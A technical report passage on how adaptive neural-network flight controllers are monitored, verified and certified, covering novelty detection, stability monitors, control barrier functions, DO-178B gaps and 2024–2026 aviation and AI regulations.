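Gupta and colleagues quantified handling by fitting a simple equation to the simulated aircraft's pitch response. After damage and full training of the network, the natural frequency was 2.02 radians per second, compared with 2.9 for the healthy aircraft. The damping ratio was 0.63 instead of 1.1, and the equivalent delay was 0.026 seconds instead of 0.005. Engineers can set limits on all three numbers. But the equation fitted the damaged aircraft less well, so the numbers are least reliable after damage, when they matter most. The primary criteria also depend on the weights settling, and it was not clear that they did in the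 F-15's most severe canard tests.

It is harder to prove that a controller meets a limit on learning time. Jacklin and colleagues state that a network flying an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful. But no general method guarantees that an algorithm will converge within a given time unless engineers make assumptions about the starting conditions and the plant.

The starting weights matter because many algorithms change the weights in whatever direction reduces the error locally. Depending on where it starts, such an algorithm may reach the best solution or stop at a poorer one. A team cannot permanently fix the starting point, because the software may restart in flight or the pilot may switch learning on in new conditions. The team can test many starting points before flight and have the supervisory program enforce a deadline for reducing the error during flight.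 If the error has not fallen enough by then, the program needs a fallback that can fly the damaged aircraft.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

Fixed limits work when engineers know a quantity's safe range. For other cases, researchers at West Virginia University, with NASA funding, developed a check that detects data unlike any from normal flight. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues applied it to the early F-15 system with the Dynamic Cell Structure network. The check uses support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around examples of normal data and needs no examples of failures.

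In its simplest form, SVDD finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data points. If the points are xᵢ, the centre is a and the radius is R, the algorithm minimises R² under the condition that:

|xᵢ − a|² ≤ R² for every i

The centre is a weighted average of the points. Most of its weights are zero, and the rest belong to points on the surface of the sphere. For a single measurement whose normal values run from 2 to 6, the two end points each have a weight of 0.5, so the centre is 4 and the radius is 2. A new reading of 7 is 3 from the centre, so it counts as novel.

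Real flight data rarely fill a sphere. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the products in the distance formula with the function:

K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/s²)

This function is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. It lets the boundary bend around the data, and the number s helps determine how closely the boundary follows them. Engineers must also choose how far outside the boundary a point may lie before the software raises an alarm. A larger distance gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

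Liu and colleagues drew the boundary around 800 data points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. Each point had seven numbers, including Mach number, angle of attack, altitude and three errors in the estimated behaviour of the aircraft. They then simulated two failures, each halfway through a ten-second run. In one, the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score rose sharply after both failures, and more so for the damaged aileron.

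They reported no rates of false or missed alarms, and two failures would be too few to estimate them. The rates matter because the detector makes so many decisions. At 20 data points a second, a false alarm on 0.1 percent of points would mean 72 an hour.

Waiting to see whether the novelty lasts can reduce false alarms. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) distinguish brief disturbances from failures by how novel the data are and for how long. But waiting also delays the response. If the software required ten novel points in a row, it would respond almost half a second after a failure, and in that time k would rise by nearly 5 in the one-gain loop with a reading of 1. Liu, Cukic and colleagues recommend combining immediate checks with slower ones that use stored data.

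The detector also has to run fast enough. In the original algorithm, computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005) divides the data into parts and combines the results. With this method, going from 800 to 1,600 points multiplies the time by only about three.

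### Checking whether learning settles

A novelty alarm detects that conditions have changed, but not whether the network remains stable under them. To check stability, Liu and colleagues built monitors from Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities such as the V in the one-gain loop's stability proof.

Four functions measure how well a Dynamic Cell Structure network represents its training data. They compare distances between the network's nodes with distances in the data, and a low value means the network represents the data well. Together they cover the movement of nodes and the strengthening of the edges between them, so engineers can watch four graphs instead of several dozen.

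The monitors showed no marked spikes before the simulated failures and a large spike when each failure occurred. Their values approached zero within about 50 data points (2.5 seconds) after the stabilator locked, but took longer after the aileron damage. The paper gives no rates of false or missed alarms.

A requirement that V must never rise would have disconnected the network in both tests, just as it began to learn. The spikes in V came from new data, not from a fault in the learning. A better requirement would limit how long V may stay high. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) gives a way to set this limit by predicting, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state.

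These monitors suit learning that takes in a new data point in every control cycle. Liu, Cukic and colleagues found them unsuitable for networks that train on stored batches. They instead attached a "validity index" to each output of those networks. In Liu's tests, the index identified regions where the network had little data or had learned poorly.

Monitors that measure how well a network fits its data can miss two of the earlier hazards. If a sensor has a constant bias, the network can fit the false readings closely, and V falls towards zero. These monitors may also miss slow drift of the weights. In the one-gain loop, V has one term for the error x and another for the gain k. With x near zero, V rises from 0.45 when k is 5 to 8.6 when k reaches 15.08, so the second term would reveal the drift. A monitor that tracked only x would give almost no warning.

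### Confidence in the network's output

Gupta and colleagues developed a tool that estimates how uncertain the network's current output is. It uses Bayesian statistics, which treat each weight as a range of values, some more likely than others, instead of a single number. The data narrow these ranges, and the tool uses them to calculate a range for the output.

For a network with output WᵀB, like the one in the later F-15, the calculation has a simple form. If the matrix P describes the uncertainty in the weights and how their errors are related, the variance of the output is:

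BᵀPB

The two-input network shows why the result depends on the input. After a long cruise with inputs of (1, 1), the data may have left a standard deviation of 0.1 in the sum of the weights but 3 in their difference. The standard deviation of the output is then 0.1 in cruise but 1.5 on approach, where the inputs are (1, 0). The tool could warn of this greater uncertainty before the aircraft began its approach.

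Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in a simulation at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The confidence interval around the network's command was narrow in normal flight and widened sharply after a canard failure, when the pilot moved the stick back and forth. After further stick movements, the interval narrowed again, though the network was still adapting. They published no threshold for disconnecting the network and no alarm rates.

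Such a threshold would be difficult to choose. The interval is widest just after damage, when the pilot most needs the network's help. Disconnecting the network whenever the interval was wide would prevent the learning that could narrow it. A designer could instead limit the size of the network's command in proportion to its uncertainty, so that the network gains authority as it learns.

Consistent data from a biased sensor can narrow the interval around a wrong value, so a narrow interval does not prove that the output is right. The tool also does not directly measure the loop's stability margin.

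### Control barrier functions

The monitors above check the network or its data. A control barrier function instead expresses the requirement as a set of states that the plant must not leave. For a quadrotor that has to stay at least a distance D_s from an obstacle, the barrier function h can be the square of its distance from the obstacle minus D_s², which is negative when the quadrotor is too close.

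To keep h from becoming negative, the controller makes sure that:

h' ≥ −γh

Here h' is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the plant may approach the boundary. At the boundary h is zero, so h may not fall any further. In each cycle, a safety filter takes the ordinary controller's command and finds the closest command that meets this condition. If the original command already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

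A quadrotor needs an extra step because its commands change its acceleration, which affects its distance only later. The designer therefore applies the same kind of condition to a second quantity, h' + γ₁h, so that the quadrotor has to start braking before it reaches the boundary.

The guarantee depends on the model. Suppose a vehicle's distance from a wall is h, its controller commands a speed u away from the wall, and wind pushes it towards the wall at 1 metre per second. Then h' = u − 1. If the vehicle is trying to reach a point beyond the wall and γ is 2, it settles where the filter stops it:

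| What the filter assumes about the wind | Where the vehicle settles |
|---|---|
| No wind | 0.50 m beyond the boundary |
| 0.8 m/s, wrong by at most 0.1 m/s | 0.05 m beyond the boundary |
| 0.8 m/s, wrong by at most 0.3 m/s | 0.05 m inside the safe set |

The last two filters use the same estimate of the wind, but only the last one allows for the actual error of 0.2 metres per second. A controller that learns the wind's effect online therefore also needs a reliable limit on how wrong its estimate can be.

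### Learning the model error in flight

Pan and colleagues tested a filter that learned without such a limit. A 38-gram quadrotor had to stay at least 1 metre from a central point, but its planned path was a circle of radius 0.8 metres, so the filter had to keep pushing the quadrotor outwards. A fan blew air across part of the circle at 18 kilometres per hour.

One version of the network learned in flight from the latest 10 seconds of data, and another was trained beforehand on 350 seconds of flight data. The results below are averages over ten trials and cover only the parts of the circle where the wind had a strong effect.

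| Controller | Time in violation | Lowest value of h |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function without learning | 31.1% | −0.34 |
| Two simpler adaptive controllers | 47.2% and 45.4% | −0.23 and −0.22 |
| Network that learned in flight | 35.3% | −0.55 |
| Network that trained beforehand | 15.9% | −0.24 |

The network that learned in flight was in violation for longer than the filter that did not learn, and it came closer to the centre. A value of −0.55 corresponds to being about 33 centimetres too close. After the first minute, the network stayed nearer to the boundary on average than the filter did. This improvement does not show in the overall averages, but a safety requirement has to cover the first minute too.

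Pan and colleagues attribute the poor start partly to "learning delay". The filter runs 100 times a second, using the latest finished model while the next one trains. In simulation, training a network of the size used in flight took 1.33 seconds. The quadrotor needed about 1.6 seconds to cross each windy part of the circle, so if training took as long in flight, the quadrotor would have nearly left the wind before a model that included that wind was ready.

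Prior training did not always help. With a constant simulated disturbance, the network trained beforehand never broke the limit. When the disturbance kept changing direction, that network was outside the limit 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for the network that learned online. The violations of the network trained beforehand were much smaller, however.

*Neural Barriers*, by many of the same researchers, adds the missing limit on the model's error. The software compares recent predictions with measurements and uses a method called conformal prediction to find a bound that a chosen share of the errors did not exceed, giving newer errors more weight. The filter then chooses a command that is safe for every error within the bound. The bound updates ten times a second and the model twice a second, so the filter can become more cautious before a better model is ready.

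This controller never exceeded the limit in simulation, but some violations remained in flight, where the quadrotor flew a figure of eight between two obstacles in a stronger wind of 7.6 metres per second.

| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Two simpler adaptive controllers | About 53% | 0.06 m |
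| Online learning, first model from 500 samples | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Online learning, first model from 2,400 samples | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Prior training on 150 s of data | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Further prior training on another 150 s | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The safest controller used no learned model but stayed furthest from the obstacles. Learning let the quadrotor fly closer, but with more violations. More prior data also brought it closer without making it safer, though with only five trials per controller the difference could be due to chance. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Pan and colleagues, because the path and wind differed and the earlier figures covered only the windy parts.

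The share of time in violation also doesn't measure how serious the violations were. The simpler adaptive controllers spent more than half the flight in violation, but they were at most about 7 centimetres too close. The network that started from 500 samples was rarely in violation, yet it came about 12 centimetres too close at its worst. A requirement for a barrier function should therefore limit both the depth and the duration of violations.

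The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it may appear. In flight, the software used a bound meant to hold with 90 percent probability at any given moment. If errors at successive updates were independent, the chance that the bound would hold for ten updates in a row would be 35 percent. The remaining 65 percent is not the risk of an accident, because real errors are not independent and one error outside the bound need not cause a collision. But a requirement has to state whether a probability applies to each moment or to the whole flight.

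The flights also used an approximate bound, whose reliability depends on the measurements used to calculate it. *Neural Barriers* derives a second bound that avoids this approximation but assumes known limits on how fast the model error can change. In one simulation with a changing disturbance, the second bound kept the robot an average of 2.62 metres from the obstacle, compared with 0.36 metres for the approximate one. A vehicle working in a confined space may not have room to stay that far from obstacles.

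### Hazards that nobody specified

All these limits depend on someone having thought of the hazard. A barrier function for two obstacles does not prevent a collision with a third. A limit on k would not detect an actuator connected the wrong way round. Liu, Cukic and colleagues accept that engineers can't list every condition a learning controller may meet, so they recommend continual monitoring.

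Novelty detection partly answers this objection because it needs examples of normal operation instead of a list of failures. According to *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025), methods such as SVDD learn a boundary around normal data without strong assumptions about the data's distribution. They can therefore flag a failure that nobody foresaw.

Engineers still have to choose what to measure. In the one-gain loop, a detector that received only the sensor reading y would detect little unusual until k was close to its limit. If it also received k, it could raise an alarm soon after k left its normal range. A detector may never flag a sensor that drifts slowly within its usual range.

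Unfamiliar data are not always a sign of danger. *Novelty detection methods for online health monitoring* (Hu, 2012) reports that a similar method for rocket turbopumps also flagged sensor faults as novel, and engineers could mistake these for faults in the pump. A novelty alarm therefore does not show whether a learning controller should adapt to damage or ignore a faulty sensor. Until another measurement reveals the cause, the software could limit learning to a range of weights that engineers have shown to be safe in both cases, if such a range exists.

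Designers must also decide whether to let the boundary of "normal" change. If it stays fixed, an aircraft that has adapted successfully to damage may set off the alarm for the rest of the flight. If it moves with new data, the detector may classify a slow, dangerous drift as normal.

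## What do certifiers require of a controller that keeps learning?

Certifiers approve a design based on evidence about that design. A manufacturer tests one version of its flight software and shows that every aircraft carries that version. If an engineer later changes the program, the manufacturer works out which tests the change affects and repeats them. The later F-15 controller could change its weights in every control cycle, with no review between changes.

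### Why approval rests on a fixed design

In 2006 Jacklin wrote that an important concern in certification is whether software behaves in service as it did in testing. He thought it reasonable to expect an adaptation law to give the same result from the same starting weights and inputs. But the controller may have to restart in flight, and engineers build it for damage and conditions they can't foresee, so in an emergency both the starting weights and the inputs may differ from those in the tests.

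Certifiers already accept gain scheduling, which some aircraft use to change their gains in flight. Engineers calculate a set of gains for each of a limited number of speeds, altitudes and configurations, and the computer selects the set that matches the current conditions. Engineers can test each set as a fixed controller. Jacklin explained in 2008 that this method does not extend to damage because a surface can fail to any degree, so engineers would need infinitely many sets.

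When a controller learns, its source code and compiled program stay the same, so reviews of them remain valid. Test results, timing measurements and service records become weaker evidence because they depend on the weights, which change.

A service record may be weaker evidence of safety for a controller that keeps learning than for a frozen one. According to Jacklin, certifiers often want failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for a single system without a backup. If that is a rate per flight hour, a fleet would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate it with 95 percent confidence. Manufacturers can't fly that many hours with a frozen controller either, so they also rely on analysis and redundancy. But all of a frozen fleet's hours count towards one design, whereas learning may give each aircraft different weights.

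Redundancy is also harder to achieve with learning controllers. DO-178B, the aviation software standard, advises developers of safety-critical software to provide it, preferably through two systems that calculate the same answer in different ways. Jacklin points out that two learning controllers may reach the same end state by different routes, so their outputs cannot be compared along the way. In the earlier example of bursting, the command was c₂ − c₁y. One channel might learn c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1, and the other c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1.5. Both command 0.5 when y is 1, but when y is 1.2 they command 0.4 and 0.3. A comparator could report a fault even though both channels are stable.

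### Jacklin's gaps in DO-178B

The FAA told developers of flight-critical software to follow DO-178B or show compliance in another way. Nobody had defined another way, so developers generally treated the standard as mandatory. Jacklin divided DO-178B's guidelines into 25 topics and judged six of them harder to satisfy for adaptive controllers.

| Topic | Why adaptation makes it harder |
|---|---|
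| Performance requirements | Gain and phase margins assume that the gains stay constant |
| Software requirements | Engineers know only roughly what the controller should achieve after damage |
| Verification plan | No procedure reliably shows that learning reaches a correct solution in time |
| Test cases and procedures | Several sets of weights may be correct, or none |
| Certification plan | Developers have no approved adaptive controller to use as a model |
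| Life cycle data | Engineers tune by trial and error and seldom record what failed |

Jacklin noted that the safety assessment, which lists failure modes and grades their severity, would be more complex, but did not count it among the harder topics. That seems too optimistic for online learning, where the severity of an update depends on the network's current weights.

Some software developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that developers could write all the required documents, but objected that the standard has no measure of whether the contents are adequate. The FAA and an engineer it designates have to judge that, and they had no earlier approval of an adaptive controller to compare with. Jacklin also doubted that certifiers would give much weight to a stability proof that only control specialists understand.

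Simulation is easier to follow but can't cover every case. Testing five values for each of three parameters takes 5³ = 125 runs (Jacklin gives 243, which is 3⁵), and each further parameter multiplies the number by five. NASA's RASCLE tool reduces the work by searching in the direction where stability falls fastest. The search can find an unstable region quickly, but it can't prove that none exists.

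According to Jacklin, a team that can't prove that its controller is reliable in every condition can compensate by giving it a narrower task, which makes the tests more specific, or by adding monitors that assess it in flight. For the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, NASA developed a method that adds small movements to the elevator and rudder and calculates the stability margins from the response. A similar method might reveal a loss of margin in a learning controller before oscillations begin.

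He also suggested that certifiers might accept a lower safety category if the pilot has to switch the controller on. His example was a Cirrus autopilot with a wing-leveling button that can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. It was certified as a tool for the pilot, not as an automatic adaptive controller. For a learning controller, though, a pilot's switch adds operational hazards, such as learning that starts too late.

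### The FAA's study of adaptive systems

The FAA later sponsored a more detailed study, though it did not adopt the findings as policy. Wilkinson and colleagues first surveyed adaptive methods, and then a team at Honeywell checked an example controller against the objectives of DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C. The controller calculates new parameters by comparing the aircraft's response with the expected response from a model. It uses them only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a failure detected by the health monitoring system.

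The team required the parameters to stay within ranges that guarantee stability and the control error to shrink to almost zero. It left out genetic algorithms because they seemed too hard to model. Its conclusions therefore apply to a more constrained controller than the F-15's.

Even so, many objectives were difficult to meet. The table gives the main ones.

| Objective | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Requirements lead completely and correctly to code | Reviewers can't easily confirm that stability survives each step, or that the requirements cover everything the controller may learn |
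| The software suits its computer | The worst-case memory use and computing time depend on what the controller has learned |
| Tests cover normal and abnormal inputs | Each input needs testing with many possible learned values |
| Test procedures state the correct results | The right output depends on past learning and on whether the controller is still converging |
| Tests cover the program's structure | Running every branch does not exercise every learned value |

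Other objectives seemed no harder than for ordinary software, including conformity with coding standards and the separation of programs that share a computer.

The one-gain loop illustrates the problem with structural coverage. Its learning law is one line of code that adds 10y² times the step length to k. A single test at k = 5 runs that line and achieves full coverage, but provides no evidence about k = 16, where the loop is unstable.

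Testers normally divide inputs into groups that the program treats alike and test examples from each group. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend doing the same for learned values and measuring how much of their range the tests cover, though they acknowledge that neither technique existed. For the one-gain loop with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the groups would be gains below 1, from 1 to 7.54, from 7.54 to 15.08, and above 15.08, but nobody knows the boundaries for a network with 23 weights.

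The team's main proposal is to deal with these problems at the level of the whole system before writing the software requirements. It sets five safety objectives:

- Engineers show during development that the algorithm is stable and converges.
- Monitors check during operation that it remains stable and converges.
- The algorithm controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off causes no dangerous transient.
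- It does not adapt to noise, or drift when the data lack variety.

Failing to meet any of these five objectives is a hazard of adaptation, so a team that followed them would have to look for several such hazards. None of the five covers forgetting, or learning from a biased sensor. A team could meet them all and still have a controller that converges smoothly on a wrong correction.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that engineers then build a safety case, derive requirements from it, and verify them mostly by mathematical analysis instead of testing. They believe this needs no major change to the regulatory framework, which may be true. But some of the necessary tools did not exist, and the team had not finished its table of objectives or tried the method on a real controller. The analysis would also depend on the accuracy of its model of the aircraft, which is least certain after damage.

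### York's two safety arguments

Alexander and colleagues at York studied what such a safety case could claim. They divide an aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. Adaptation is meant to make part of the unsafe region safe, for example by keeping an aircraft with a damaged wing under control.

One argument is that the adaptive system is at least as safe as a conventional one. Its three goals are that the adaptive system behaves like the conventional one in normal flight, behaves like it in abnormal conditions that the conventional system handles safely, and remains safe in some conditions where the conventional system would not. The two systems' behaviour can differ under the first two goals if the differences have no significant effect on how the aircraft flies.

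This argument also assumes that behaviour meant for damaged aircraft cannot increase the risk in the first two regions. Alexander and colleagues say that this assumption should perhaps be a goal, which the manufacturer would have to prove. It should be a goal, because learning can cause harm even when the aircraft is undamaged. In the one-gain loop, ordinary sensor noise drives a healthy plant from safe operation to instability.

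Suppose, for illustration, that damage that a conventional controller cannot handle occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and that learning saves half of those aircraft. Learning then prevents one accident in 20 million hours. If it also causes one accident in 10 million hours on healthy aircraft, it causes twice as many accidents as it prevents. Flight tests of only damaged aircraft would not reveal this.

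The other argument is that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British safety law. The manufacturer has to show that adaptation makes some unsafe conditions safe, that no conventional method could provide the same benefit, that reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and that the remaining risk is tolerable. This argument suits a controller that has no conventional equivalent. But it still depends implicitly on the assumption about normal flight, and the manufacturer has to compare costs and benefits for accidents so rare that it has little data on them.

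Engineers can support either argument by running the adaptive and conventional controllers on the same inputs and comparing the results. This works only where the conventional controller is safe, so they need simulated damage to test beyond that region. If the controller learns online, they also have to decide which version of the weights to compare, because a controller that matches at delivery may not match later.

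York proposes proving that the limits on learning are safe, instead of proving that each learned response is safe. Alexander and colleagues warn that limits on individual actuators could prevent the unusual movements that a damaged aircraft needs. They would instead set limits on the motion of the whole aircraft, but leave control engineers to judge whether the sensors provide enough information for this. They call their arguments tentative because they had no existing safety cases for adaptive flight control to learn from.

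A safety case must also remain valid as the controller changes. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes monitoring its assumptions during operation, analysing how any deviation affects the argument, and changing the system or the argument in response.

In the one-gain loop, for example, the limit of 7.5 on k assumes a delay of at most 0.1 seconds. If a monitor measures a delay of 0.12 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at k = 12.5, so a gain margin of two requires k to stay below 6.25. Software could lower the limit immediately because engineers worked out beforehand how it depends on the delay. If a deviation needs new analysis or a certifier's judgement, that work would have to wait until after the flight.

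### The rules in 2026

Most official texts on machine learning in aviation focus on networks that stop learning before approval. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning that covers models trained offline and frozen before approval, and excludes online learning. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance.

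EASA has since begun to turn this work into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, so a controller like the one on the Citation would not be covered until a later step. EASA also published a proposed new issue of its concept paper in June 2026.

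In September, EASA (2026) outlined this framework for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage deteriorating performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It does not discuss controllers that change their own weights in flight. The framework's four levels of AI are based on how people and the system share the work, so a frozen controller and a learning one could be assigned the same level even though their hazards differ.

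The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The roadmap is a plan, not an approved way of showing compliance. Research for the FAA has concentrated on learned AI. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence that a manufacturer should provide for static networks trained offline, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

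The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE set out to write a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. They planned for the first issue to cover only models that learn offline, which again leaves out a controller like the F-15's.

Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including measures for monitoring a system in operation and assuring it again after changes. These measures suit a network that its manufacturer replaces from time to time better than one that updates itself in every control cycle. Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" for all but the lowest of its four safety levels. A developer may still use the technique but would have to justify it.

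The Artificial Intelligence Act expressly allows for systems that continue to learn. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with such feedback loops. A controller has this kind of loop when its commands shape the data it learns from. The article does not mention rising gains or lost stability margins, so a manufacturer would have to find those hazards under the Act's general duty to identify foreseeable risks.

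The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 15 will not apply directly to certified aircraft, but the Act requires EU aviation rules to take its requirements into account. EASA's November 2025 proposal is meant to do this.

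The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest towards approving change in advance. A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include automatic updates, but only within the limits it describes. The FDA has no authority over aircraft, so its plans are only a possible model for aviation.

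| Text | Position on online learning | Are hazards of adaptation covered? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178B and C | No special provision | Only through the general safety assessment |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Outside its scope | No, because the model is frozen |
| EASA's 2026 outline | Silent | It suggests questions about data drift and unexpected behaviour |
| FAA roadmap | Treats it as a separate problem | It warns that learning may weaken safety |
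| SAE and EUROCAE standard | Outside the planned first issue | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provides for new assurance after changes | Through general safety analysis |
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Discourages AI fault correction at higher safety levels | Through general hazard analysis |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Permits it with safeguards | It names feedback loops only |
| FDA change control plans | Permit authorised changes within limits | Yes, for the changes in the plan |

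### Should the controller be frozen?

The case for freezing is that it keeps the evidence valid. Test results continue to describe the controller, redundant channels remain comparable, and if an aircraft crashes, investigators know which weights its controller was using. Freezing also fits the existing rules, so a manufacturer can seek approval without first persuading an authority to accept new kinds of evidence.

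The argument against freezing the controller is that the aircraft may change so much that the test evidence no longer applies. If a wing loses part of its surface, a frozen controller still behaves as tested, but the tests assumed an intact wing. On the F-15, learning more than doubled the stability margins after one severe simulated canard failure. Freezing the network would have lost that benefit, but it would also have avoided the roll oscillation that the network caused in other tests.

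Both sides can be right, because learning adds risk for little benefit in normal flight, but after severe damage a fixed controller may leave the pilot with no way to recover. Wilkinson and colleagues' example controller reflects this by staying fixed until a trigger starts the learning. The trigger is the weak point, since York's argument holds only if the controller quickly and reliably recognises when the aircraft is leaving the safe region.

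False alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. Suppose the trigger operates wrongly once in 100,000 flight hours and severe damage occurs once in 10 million. For every damaged aircraft, 100 healthy ones would then start using learned parameters. The manufacturer would still have to show that learning is safe on a healthy aircraft, although the trigger would make such learning far less frequent.

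A compromise is to let the system collect data in service but require approval of each update before use. Agogino and colleagues describe how a manufacturer can retrain a model offline after a set period or number of operations, then replace the old static model with the new one. The weights stay fixed in flight, and engineers can test whether the new version has improved as intended and whether it has forgotten anything the old one had learned.

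This method suits slow changes. If an engine wears over thousands of hours, its update can wait while the manufacturer compares data from many engines. Some hazards remain, because the data come from flights under the old controller and may not show how the new one will behave. The method can help with sudden damage only if software does the checking, as in Diemert and Weber's water heater. Even then, a damaged aircraft may have only a few seconds for the check and no accurate model of itself to simulate.
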